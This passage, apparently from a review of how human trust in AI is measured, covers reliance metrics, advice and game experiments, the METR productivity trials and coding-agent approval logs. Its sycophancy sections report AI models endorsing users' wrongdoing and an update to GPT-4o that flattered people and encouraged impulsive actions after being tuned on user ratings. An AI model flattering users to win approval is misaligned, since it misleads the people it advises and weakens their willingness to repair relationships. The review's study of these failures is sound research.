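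Before giving people these controls, McDonald and Gonzalez had 59 people compare the new agent, its settings hidden and neutral, to one that had trained only with itself. The new agent scored higher in four of five kitchens, and people preferred it in the same four. Preferences and scores can agree closely when one partner is clearly better.

In the main experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the new agent. They could adjust the settings of one version, could see but not change the settings of another, and could not see the settings of the third. After each round, they rated on a 21-step scale how predictable, effective and enjoyable the partner was. With the score held constant, the ratings differed from those of the version with hidden settings by the following amounts:

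| Version | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings visible but fixed | +1.8 | +0.4 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Settings under the player's control | +2.1 | +1.6 | +1.4 |

Delivering one more dish raised the ratings of effectiveness and enjoyment by about 1.2 steps each, slightly less than control did.

Visible settings made the partner seem more predictable but hardly more effective or enjoyable. This suggests that people can dislike a partner they understand, which matters for interpreting low trust. Explaining the AI's behaviour might not help if people are bothered that they can't change it.

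The effectiveness ratings may also be biased. Players rated a partner they controlled as more effective even when the team delivered the same number of dishes. They may have noticed a real difference, such as an easier round with fewer collisions, or they may have given the partner credit for their own plans. Both explanations are consistent with the score.

Participants earned a bonus for each dish, yet in three of the five kitchens they tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, although different settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people gave up some points for a more predictable partner. But participants had only three practice rounds with the controls in each kitchen, so they may not have known which settings were best.

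### Inferring trust from play

Several researchers have tried to infer trust from how people play, to avoid the interruptions and biases of questionnaires. *Action Over Words* (Jafari Meimandi, Bolton and Beling, 2024) used people's actions in Overcooked, played with AI partners of different ability, to predict their trust. It reports insights comparable to those from questionnaires. If so, an AI could adjust to its partner's trust during the game without stopping to ask.

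Eye movements may add information. Ries (2025), in *Gaze-informed signatures of trust and collaboration in human-autonomy teams*, tracked where players looked as they worked with clumsy, rigid and adaptive agents. *Eyes on the Game* (2024) combined eye movements with actions to predict players' answers to a question about trust. The two together predicted best, but eye movements were more useful early in the game and actions were more useful later, perhaps because players watch an unfamiliar partner closely before their actions reveal what they think of it.

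A program that learns to predict questionnaire answers also learns their biases. If people give a partner higher trust ratings after a win, whoever deserves the credit, a program could predict the ratings well by tracking the score. It would then report rising trust in an idle partner whenever the person was winning alone. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) reports a possible sign of this bias. Across 21 games with an AI teammate, trust averaged 3.4 among people who won and 2.4 among those who lost or drew. The difference was not statistically significant, and winners may also have had better teammates in those games.

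Researchers could reduce this problem by testing the predictions against a choice like the one McKee and colleagues gave their participants, instead of a questionnaire. If a program predicts high trust from someone's play, that person should be more willing to play with the same partner again. That willingness also depends on boredom and on how well people think they would do alone, so it would not be a pure measure of trust.

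The kitchen layout also affects how much players' behavior can show about trust. In Forced Coordination, people have to put onions on the counter whatever they think of the AI, so their handovers are weak evidence of trust. In Counter Circuit, they can keep the onions and do the work themselves, so a person who stops passing onions may have lost trust in the AI. Signs of trust are therefore easier to find in Counter Circuit, although its score is a less reliable measure of cooperation than Forced Coordination's.

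## Experiments that compare stated trust with behaviour

In a game such as Overcooked, it is hard to tell whether a player's behaviour reflects trust in the AI or the demands of the game. This is easier in experiments on advice, where a person usually answers a question, sees an AI's recommendation and then gives a final answer. Researchers can compare how the answer changed with what the person says about trust.

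### How researchers measure reliance on advice

The simplest measure is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's advice / all final answers

Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and 80 of the final answers match the advice. The agreement rate is 80 per cent. But the person may have given many of those answers before seeing the advice. The switch rate leaves such cases out:

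switch rate = answers changed to match the AI / first answers that differed from the AI's

If the person first disagreed with the AI on 35 questions and switched on 15 of them, the switch rate is 15/35, or 43 per cent.

When the answer is a number, such as a price, people can also move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

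If someone first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 55, their weight of advice is (55 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The measure becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the advice. A person who moves from 58 to 61 after advice of 60 gets a weight of 1.5, although their answer hardly changed.

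These three measures don't show whether following the advice was a good idea. For that, Raees and Papangelis describe two rates of appropriate reliance, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

relative AI reliance = switches to the right answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

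In the following invented example, two people give the same first answers to 100 yes-or-no questions but switch on different ones:

| First answer | AI's advice | Questions | Switches by person A | Switches by person B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 3 | 7 |

A and B both have an agreement rate of 80 per cent and a switch rate of 43 per cent. But A's relative AI reliance is 12/20 = 0.6 and relative self-reliance is 12/15 = 0.8, while B's are 8/20 = 0.4 and 8/15 = 0.53. A ends with 79 right answers and B with 71, which is close to what B would get by switching at random.

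Ten of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used this approach. Another ten considered only final answers, and counted every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and every rejection of right advice as under-reliance. By that standard, A over-relied on 13 of the AI's 25 wrong recommendations, or 52 per cent. But in ten of those cases, A had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. The remaining two studies measured whether the advice left people better or worse off than they would have been alone.

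The two newer rates require people to answer before they see the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies used this design. Outside the laboratory, people usually see an AI's answer straight away. If answering first changes how they treat the advice, the method alters the behaviour it is meant to measure.

### How well stated trust predicts reliance

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility and compared reliance with stated trust. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. The participants read about the grades and backgrounds of 15 students and judged whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave predictions, four of which were wrong. About half of the participants made a first judgment before seeing each prediction, and the others saw the prediction immediately. At the end, everyone filled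 in a trust questionnaire.

Stated trust had a correlation of 0.25 with the agreement rate. Among people who had answered first, it also had a correlation of 0.25 with the switch rate. By the earlier formula for weak correlations, if two people are chosen at random, there is about a 58 per cent chance that the one who reports more trust also agrees with the AI more often. Spillner and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance are related but distinct, and that researchers should measure both.

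The true link may be stronger than 0.25 suggests, because 15 decisions give only a rough estimate of how much a person relies on an AI. If everyone had been equally likely to agree with the AI, at the average rate of 73 per cent, chance alone could have given people's agreement rates a standard deviation of up to 0.114. The observed figure was 0.125. Lasting differences between people could therefore account for as little as a sixth of the variance, in which case even a perfect measure of trust would correlate with the agreement rate at only about 0.41. This calculation exaggerates the role of chance if some students' cases were much easier than others, but a longer series of decisions might still show a considerably closer link.

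The agreement rate also includes a lot of agreement that has nothing to do with the AI. If *m* is the share of first answers that already match the advice, *s* is the switch rate, and people who agree from the start stay with their answer, then

agreement rate = *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*

This experiment's average agreement rate of 0.73 and average switch rate of 0.35 give an *m* of about 0.59. Roughly four-fifths of the agreement would then have occurred even if everyone had ignored the AI. The figure is approximate because the agreement rate covers both groups and the switch rate covers only one.

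*Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024) reports similar correlations from a very different task. People searched a map of social media posts for signs of an epidemic while an AI suggested posts to look at. Those who agreed more strongly that they had trusted the AI also used more of its suggestions, with a correlation of 0.31 in an easy version of the task and 0.25 in a hard one. Earlier results vary more. Spillner and colleagues cite some studies with weak correlations and others with none, including a 2020 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which subjective measures did not predict performance.

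In the student support task, asking people to answer first raised the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by a factor of about 1.6. This was unexpected, because researchers have recommended the approach as a way of making people think before they accept advice, and it had reduced over-reliance in an earlier experiment. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked through a case were more open to the AI's prediction. The task included only four wrong predictions, so the result may depend on those particular students. The workflow had no overall effect on stated trust, so trust ratings alone would not have revealed the increase in over-reliance.

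### Whether explanations improve decisions or only raise trust

Developers often add explanations to AI advice, hoping people will follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. An explanation could also make the AI seem more trustworthy without helping anyone spot its mistakes.

Some participants in the student support experiment saw an explanation highlighting the three facts about the student that best supported the prediction. Among people who answered before seeing the prediction, those shown explanations reported slightly more trust than those without them (3.34 against 3.20 on a five-point scale). Among people who saw the prediction at once, those shown explanations reported slightly less (3.09 against 3.25). Explanations had no detectable effect on over-reliance in either group. Spillner and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations came from simple rules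 and could not have revealed a systematic weakness in the AI, so this was not a favourable test of explanations.

Similarly, in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, explanations that listed influential factors or showed similar examples had no clear effect on appropriate reliance. Second opinions helped, as did features that forced people to think before accepting advice. But each of these findings rests on one to three studies, and the student support experiment contradicts the finding about forcing people to think.

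Language models can now write out their reasoning step by step, which gives people much more to check than three highlighted facts. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied how well people check it. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers had inserted errors into most of the reasoning. Participants said whether it contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. The averages were as follows:

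| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inserted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust had a correlation of 0.82 with agreement and −0.45 with reporting an error. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people trust a model when they like its verdict, regardless of how good its reasoning is, and that people who trust it examine the reasoning less.

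The correlations also fit a more favourable interpretation. Participants answered the question about errors first, so some may have reported low trust because they had just found one, as they should if their trust is calibrated. Average trust was one point lower when the reasoning contained an invented detail than when it contained no inserted error. On moral questions without an agreed answer, a person who accepts a verdict also has some reason to trust the system with similar questions. Since people gave both ratings on the same seven-point scale, one after the other, part of the 0.82 correlation may come from a wish to be consistent.

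The experiment's results on tone are harder to attribute to other causes, because Park and colleagues assigned the tone at random. When the reasoning used confident phrases such as "without doubt", the odds that people reported an error were about 39 per cent lower than with neutral wording, but their trust ratings were the same. A trust questionnaire would not have revealed that people were checking less carefully.

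Participants also noticed few of the missing steps, which is a concern because people can't compare a missing step with anything on the page. In ordinary use they would probably notice even fewer, since nobody would be asking them to look for errors. Every participant saw some reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether people would have judged the verdicts better or worse without it.

Showing people the underlying evidence may help more than explaining the AI's reasoning. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) asked non-experts to judge factual claims with an AI's help and let them open the evidence behind its advice. People consulted the evidence with every kind of explanation, but less often when the AI had explained itself in ordinary language. They still consulted it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. In the models that treat trust as reduced monitoring, less checking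 would count as more trust. Checking less is a sensible response to a good explanation, but an explanation can also omit a crucial step without seeming flawed.

### Letting an AI act alone

Accepting advice is a limited kind of reliance, because the person sees the answer before using it. People take a larger risk when they let an AI act without review. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both decisions in live trivia tournaments. Its 23 experienced players formed nine teams, which chose AI teammates from a pool of 16.

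On some questions, any player, including the AIs, could press a buzzer and answer alone. A wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question and could cost it points. Teams could mute an AI, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game. In one game, an AI buzzed early and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the players immediately asked to mute the AI.

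Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active throughout. Those eight gained 79 per cent of what they could have gained with perfect foresight. But 73 per cent of the muting decisions came later than ideal, and by then an AI might already have lost points for its team. Gor and colleagues call this late muting over-reliance. Perfect foresight is a harsh standard, though, since a team has little reason to mute an AI until it has seen the AI make mistakes.

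On other questions, each team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw the answers of its two AI teammates, with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer. The share of right answers was as follows:

| Who answered | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The human players, before seeing the AIs' answers | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Whichever of the two AIs was right, if either was | 77.6% |
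| The team, after seeing the AIs' answers | 81.7% |

Teams replaced a right answer with an AI's wrong one in only 1.7 per cent of the cases where they could have done so, and failed to adopt an AI's right answer in 3.9 per cent. Both average rates of appropriate reliance were therefore close to 1. However, when one AI repeated the team's own wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5 per cent of the time.

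The explanations also persuaded players partly for poor reasons. Teams tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or used wording similar to the question's. The best signs that an AI was right were an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning in its explanation. References to specific clues in the question both persuaded players and indicated that the answer was right.

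Gor and colleagues infer trust from these choices, but the choices show more than one kind of trust. A muted AI could no longer buzz, but its team still saw its suggestions on the other questions. Players could therefore distrust an AI's judgment about when to answer and still value its knowledge.

### Reliance without trust

People can rely on an AI they don't trust, like the clerk described earlier who has to follow a program's recommendations. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students as the students compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. The students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI but asked the AI more often. They worried about looking incompetent or bothering someone if they asked a person, whereas the AI was private and always available. One said,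 "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

The study had only eight students, so it can't show how common this is. It also relied on the students' own accounts of their habits, so their reports of reliance may be as biased as their reports of trust. A record of how often they asked each source would be stronger evidence. But the reasons they gave are plausible, and questionnaires about an AI's reliability or honesty would not reveal them.

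In about half of the cases in the trivia tournaments, the players had no answer of their own or little confidence in it. In those cases, they adopted an AI's answer 96.3 per cent of the time. A wrong answer on these questions earned nothing, the same as no answer, so accepting the AI's answer made sense even for a team that thought it was probably wrong.

A harder task can increase reliance without increasing trust. In the epidemic experiment, Ha and colleagues made the task harder by lowering the share of relevant posts on the map from about 36 to 9 per cent. People used 57 per cent of the AI's batches of suggestions in the hard version and 50 per cent in the easy one, but they did not report more trust in the hard version and may have reported slightly less. The use of suggestions would therefore have been a misleading measure of trust. However, the AI was less accurate in the hard version,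 so difficulty was not the only difference.

Confidence in one's own ability can have the opposite effect. Ha and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who knew a task well reported more trust in an AI but followed its advice less. This can be reasonable, because whether to follow the advice also depends on how accurate people expect to be on their own. Someone who thinks an AI is right 80 per cent of the time should ignore it if they expect to be right 90 per cent of the time, while someone who thinks it is right only 60 per cent of the time should follow it if they would otherwise be guessing.

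Effort matters too. Suppose a person believes that an AI's answer is right with probability *p*, that a mistake would cost *L*, and that checking the answer would cost *c* and reveal any mistake. Checking is worthwhile only if

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

With *p* = 0.9 and *c* = £1, the person should check an answer when a mistake would cost £20, because the expected loss is £2. When a mistake would cost only £5, the expected loss is 50p and checking isn't worth it, although the person trusts the AI equally in both cases. Raees and Papangelis describe research that fits this account, in which people are less likely to accept bad advice on tasks where a right answer is worth the effort, such as an email to their boss, than on tasks where little depends on it, such as judging the mood of a tweet. Time pressure raises *c*, and Pal and colleagues cite studies in which people with little time relied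 on AI systems they did not trust.

The weak correlations between trust and reliance therefore don't show that trust ratings are inaccurate. Experimenters who want to infer trust from behaviour have to hold constant effort, stakes and people's self-confidence.

### Games played for money

Many experiments on advice use imaginary situations, so participants lose nothing by following a bad recommendation, whereas economic games give them something to lose. In the Trust Game described earlier, a player who sends 60 of their 100 points keeps 40, and the partner receives triple the amount sent, or 180. The player ends with 130 if the partner returns 90, but only 40 if the partner returns nothing. The player gains by sending points only if the partner returns more than a third of what it receives.

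*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* used both this game and trust questions to test whether people trust a more humanlike chatbot more. Each of 2,400 people in six countries chatted with one of four versions of the same chatbot. The most humanlike version had a human name, wrote informally at varying speeds, and was warm and curious about the user. The least humanlike version was plain and factual.

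People rated the first version as more humanlike and wrote more messages to it. But they sent it almost the same number of points as they sent the least humanlike version, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. A further test ruled out differences of 0.2 standard deviations or more. Stated trust did not rise overall either, so it matched behaviour in the game.

The chats were friendly and covered everyday subjects such as food, so they gave participants little reason to expect more points back from an AI that was trying to maximise its own points. The result may not apply to conversations that show whether an AI is honest or competent.

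Results for single countries were less uniform. In Brazil, more humanlike design raised stated trust, while in Japan one of the humanlike versions lowered it. This evidence is too weak to conclude that trust ratings are more sensitive to culture than behaviour is. The researchers compared three humanlike versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. At the usual significance threshold, about five would appear significant by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere. The researchers describe these results as exploratory.

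In a social dilemma, each person does best by not cooperating, but everyone would be better off if all cooperated. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example with two players, and the public goods game extends the idea to groups. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put 236 people in groups of three and added a programmed fourth player to each group, introducing it as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put in a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players.

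A player who contributes a token gets back 1.5/4 = 0.375 tokens, a net loss of 0.625. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 150 tokens, compared with 100 if nobody contributes. But a player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything ends with 100 + 300 × 0.375 = 212.5 tokens.

People contributed about the same amount whether the fourth player was supposedly a human or an AI. Each extra point of trust they reported after playing was associated with 3.71 more tokens contributed (p = 0.046). In a separate analysis of the groups with a supposed AI, each extra point of reported trust in the AI was associated with 7.33 more tokens (p = 0.006).

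This result is consistent with stated trust predicting costly cooperation but doesn't establish it, because participants were asked about trust only after they had contributed. People in generous groups contributed more, because they tended to match what the group had given in the previous round. They also had good reason to report that their group was trustworthy. Generosity in the group could therefore have raised both contributions and trust. To test whether trust affects contributions, experimenters would have to ask about it before the first round.

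Participants saw only the group's total contribution, so they could not tell what the AI had given. In about a third of the groups, the programmed player contributed nothing in any round. Participants nevertheless tended to rate the AI as trustworthy and fair, and most thought it had helped the group. Those ratings must have come from the group's results or from general attitudes to AI.

Trusting a partner can give people a reason not to cooperate. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma mutual cooperation earns each player 1, mutual defection earns 0, defecting against a cooperator earns 2, and cooperating with a defector loses 0.5. If a player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability *p*, defecting earns 2*p* on average, and cooperating earns *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) = 1.5*p* − 0.5. Defecting therefore earns 0.5 + 0.5*p* more than cooperating, and this difference grows as the player becomes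 more confident that the partner will cooperate.

People may be especially willing to take advantage of machines in this way. Mutzner and colleagues cite Jurgis Karpus and colleagues (2021) on the idea that people exploit AI partners because the partners seem less sensitive to social cues and punishment. If so, a person could honestly report that an AI partner is dependable and defect for that reason.

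Most people do not seem to exploit members of their own group whom they expect to cooperate. After the public goods game, participants played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with another member and predicted that member's choice. Nearly half expected cooperation and cooperated, and about a quarter expected defection and defected. Only 10 to 20 per cent expected cooperation but defected themselves. The experiment did not test how people would treat a partner they knew to be a machine. Mutzner and colleagues note that other researchers found less cooperation in groups where people believed all their partners were machines.

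### When an experiment can call a decision a mistake

Terms such as "over-reliance" imply that people decided badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that experimenters can draw this conclusion only if participants had enough information for a perfectly rational person to identify the best decision. Participants need to know how likely the possible outcomes are, how the AI's advice relates to them, and how the experimenters will score each choice.

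Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed in some way. Only ten of those 39 studies gave participants in at least one condition enough information to support such a conclusion.

The argument depends on the difference between a bad decision and a bad result. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a study in which people see a weather forecast and decide whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain is 30 per cent, and people lose 10 points for getting wet and 1 point for carrying an umbrella. Those who leave the umbrella at home lose 3 points on average, so taking it is the right decision, even on a day that turns out dry.

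Rates of appropriate reliance are calculated from outcomes, so people can score badly even when their strategy is sensible. In the student support experiment, the AI was right on 73 per cent of cases, and participants who answered first were right on 67 per cent before they saw its advice. If they had known these figures but could not tell which predictions were wrong, they would have done best by accepting every prediction. Their relative self-reliance would then have been 0, and they would have over-relied on every wrong prediction. A low rate can therefore mean that the information on the screen was not good enough for participants to spot the AI's mistakes.

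Unclear scoring also affects comparisons between trust and behaviour. Participants in that experiment received a flat £3, so their pay didn't indicate which mistakes mattered most. Some may have tried to be right as often as possible, while others may have thought it worse to leave a struggling student without support than to offer it to one who didn't need it.

Suppose a participant considers failing to support a student who drops out four times as bad as supporting one who would have graduated. The participant should then offer support whenever a student's chance of dropping out is above 20 per cent. If the AI predicts that a student will graduate, and the participant correctly believes that such predictions are right 73 per cent of the time, the chance of dropping out is still 27 per cent. The participant should therefore overrule every prediction of graduation, despite having perfectly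 calibrated trust in the AI. To tell this behaviour apart from distrust, experimenters would have to state the cost of each kind of mistake and pay participants accordingly.

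## Field trials and deployed assistants: user reports against measured outcomes

Researchers have to create stakes for participants in laboratory experiments, but people who use AI at work or for personal advice already have something to lose. They may also use it for months, long enough to form habits and change their minds about it. However, researchers have less control in these settings, because users decide whether to use the AI and what to use it for. If users only give it tasks that it does well, its success rate and their trust in it may both be high, but researchers can't tell from either how well it would handle the rest of their work.

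### What developers believed about their speed

A randomised trial restores some of this control. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports one run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

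The developers forecast the effect of AI before each task and estimated it again after the trial. Experts who had read about the design also made forecasts:

| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

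The developers thought AI had made them faster, but it had made them slower. Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI and takes 119 with it. A developer who believes AI cut the time by 20 per cent must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes (119/0.8) without it. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they had no direct way to notice the error.

The participants could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged what the AI contributed.

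The measured effect also depends on self-reports, because the developers logged their own hours. But after finishing a task, it is much easier to log how long it took than to estimate how long it would have taken under other conditions. Becker and colleagues also had screen recordings of much of the work, and other ways of measuring the outcome gave a similar slowdown.

The developers estimated speed, not trust, but their estimates matter for trust ratings because people who overestimate an AI's help have a mistaken reason to trust it. The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Judging individual suggestions carefully did not give them an accurate view of the AI's overall effect.

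The trial involved early-2025 tools and people who knew large, complicated projects unusually well. It is useful evidence about self-reports but a poor guide to how much AI helps programmers now.

### When people refuse to work without AI

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI reduced completion times by an estimated 18 per cent for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase) and 4 per cent for the new ones (from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase). Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

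METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than measured, because many developers had come to rely on AI too much to take part fully. Some declined to join, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also made people less willing to work without it.

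An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that AI saves 10 per cent of the time on 70 tasks and 60 per cent on another 30, and that all the tasks are equally long. The average saving is 25 per cent. If developers hold back half of the 30 tasks, the trial will measure

(70 × 10 + 15 × 60) / 85 = 19 per cent

If they hold back all 30, it will measure only 10 per cent. People's attitudes to an AI can therefore bias objective scores as well as self-reports, by determining which tasks researchers can measure.

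The time logs also became less reliable. Developers who gave a task to an AI agent often worked on something else while they waited, and it was unclear how much of that time to count. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and trials with fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

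### Asking about value instead of speed

The developers' estimates may be off partly because of the question they were asked. A researcher who uses AI to build an elaborate chart in an hour instead of a day gains little if nobody needed the chart. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) therefore asked about the value of their work as well as their speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three differently worded questions about value, the median estimates were between 1.4 and 2 times the value of their work without AI.

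Two of the value questions should have produced roughly the same answer but did not, so the wording still affected the results. Only about 2 per cent of the people contacted by email responded to the survey, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have given more accurate answers because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected. METR leans towards the first explanation. It also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see published work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

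### Flattery and trust

Developers can check a time log to see whether they worked as fast as they thought, but people who ask a chatbot for personal advice rarely have anything similar to check it against. They may judge the advice partly by whether they like it. This is a problem if the chatbot is sycophantic, meaning it flatters people or agrees with them too readily.

Myra Cheng and colleagues posted *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in October 2025, with two experiments on 1,604 people in total. *Science* published an expanded version in March 2026, with three experiments on 2,405 people. The researchers first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins.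 The most popular human reply was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

In the first experiment of the 2025 version, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from an online forum. Forum readers had judged the person who posted each dispute to be in the wrong. Participants read an AI response that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum.

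In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified in some conversations and as unjustified in others. The differences between the agreeing and the disagreeing AI were as follows:

| Average rating | Imagined dispute | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
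| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's responses | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

The agreeing AI left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship by apologising, trying to make things better or changing their own behaviour. But they trusted it more and rated it more highly, so anyone comparing the two versions by trust ratings would have chosen the agreeing one.

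The first experiment is better evidence that this trust was misplaced, because outsiders had judged the writer to be at fault. In the second, the researchers heard only the participant's side. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the chatbot that agreed with them gave the better advice.

Neither experiment included a neutral AI, so the gap in trust could come from people liking agreement, resenting criticism, or both. The second experiment also does not compare a bad adviser with a good one, because a chatbot that condemns someone's conduct whatever they tell it is not especially trustworthy.

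The ratings of trust and willingness to repair are also self-reports. The *Science* version has some evidence closer to behaviour. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, people who received the less flattering answers admitted fault much more often in follow-up messages.

Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, told Stanford (2026) that users know models flatter them. But participants described the agreeing chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disagreeing one. Knowing about flattery may not help people notice it when a chatbot agrees with them.

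Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered an experiment that could show whether people value agreement for its own sake or mistake it for accuracy. Each participant answers 30 multiple-choice questions and sees an AI's response to each, which may be right or wrong and may agree or disagree with the participant. Participants rate the responses before and after learning the correct answer. If they stop liking wrong responses that agreed with them, their first ratings reflected a mistake that feedback can correct. If they still like those responses, better information will not remove the preference.

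### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI learned in 2025 that user approval can mislead a developer. On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

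The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The theory predicts this danger when a model is optimised for ratings. However, OpenAI made several changes at once, including to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and its early assessment does not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

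User approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the finished model. Before the release, a small number of users tried the update, and their ratings, preferences and usage suggested they liked it. The automated test results looked good too, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. After talking to the model, some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

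The warning therefore came from subjective reports. The testers did not have a better measure than the users, but they knew how OpenAI wanted its models to behave and were looking for problems. Users who pressed a button after a response were mostly saying whether they liked it. In a shorter account written a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help if people eventually regret following flattering advice, but it will not help much if, as in the experiments, they become surer that they were right.

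### Approval and interruption in coding agents

Researchers can use usage logs to see how people treat an AI without asking them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before each action, but users could let it act without asking. They could also interrupt it while it was working.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 per cent. If approval without checking is a sign of trust, experienced users trusted the agent more. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts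 working until it stops.)

Both figures can rise because interrupting can take the place of approving actions in advance. A user who is asked to approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, and so rarely needs to interrupt. Once the user turns off the permission requests, interrupting is the only way to step in.

A simple model shows how far this explanation goes. Let *a* be the share of turns in which the agent acts without asking, and *d* the share in which the user wants to correct it. Suppose that every correction is an interruption when the agent acts without asking, but that only a share *f* of corrections are interruptions when the user approves each action. Then

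interruption rate = *d* × [*a* + (1 − *a*)*f*]

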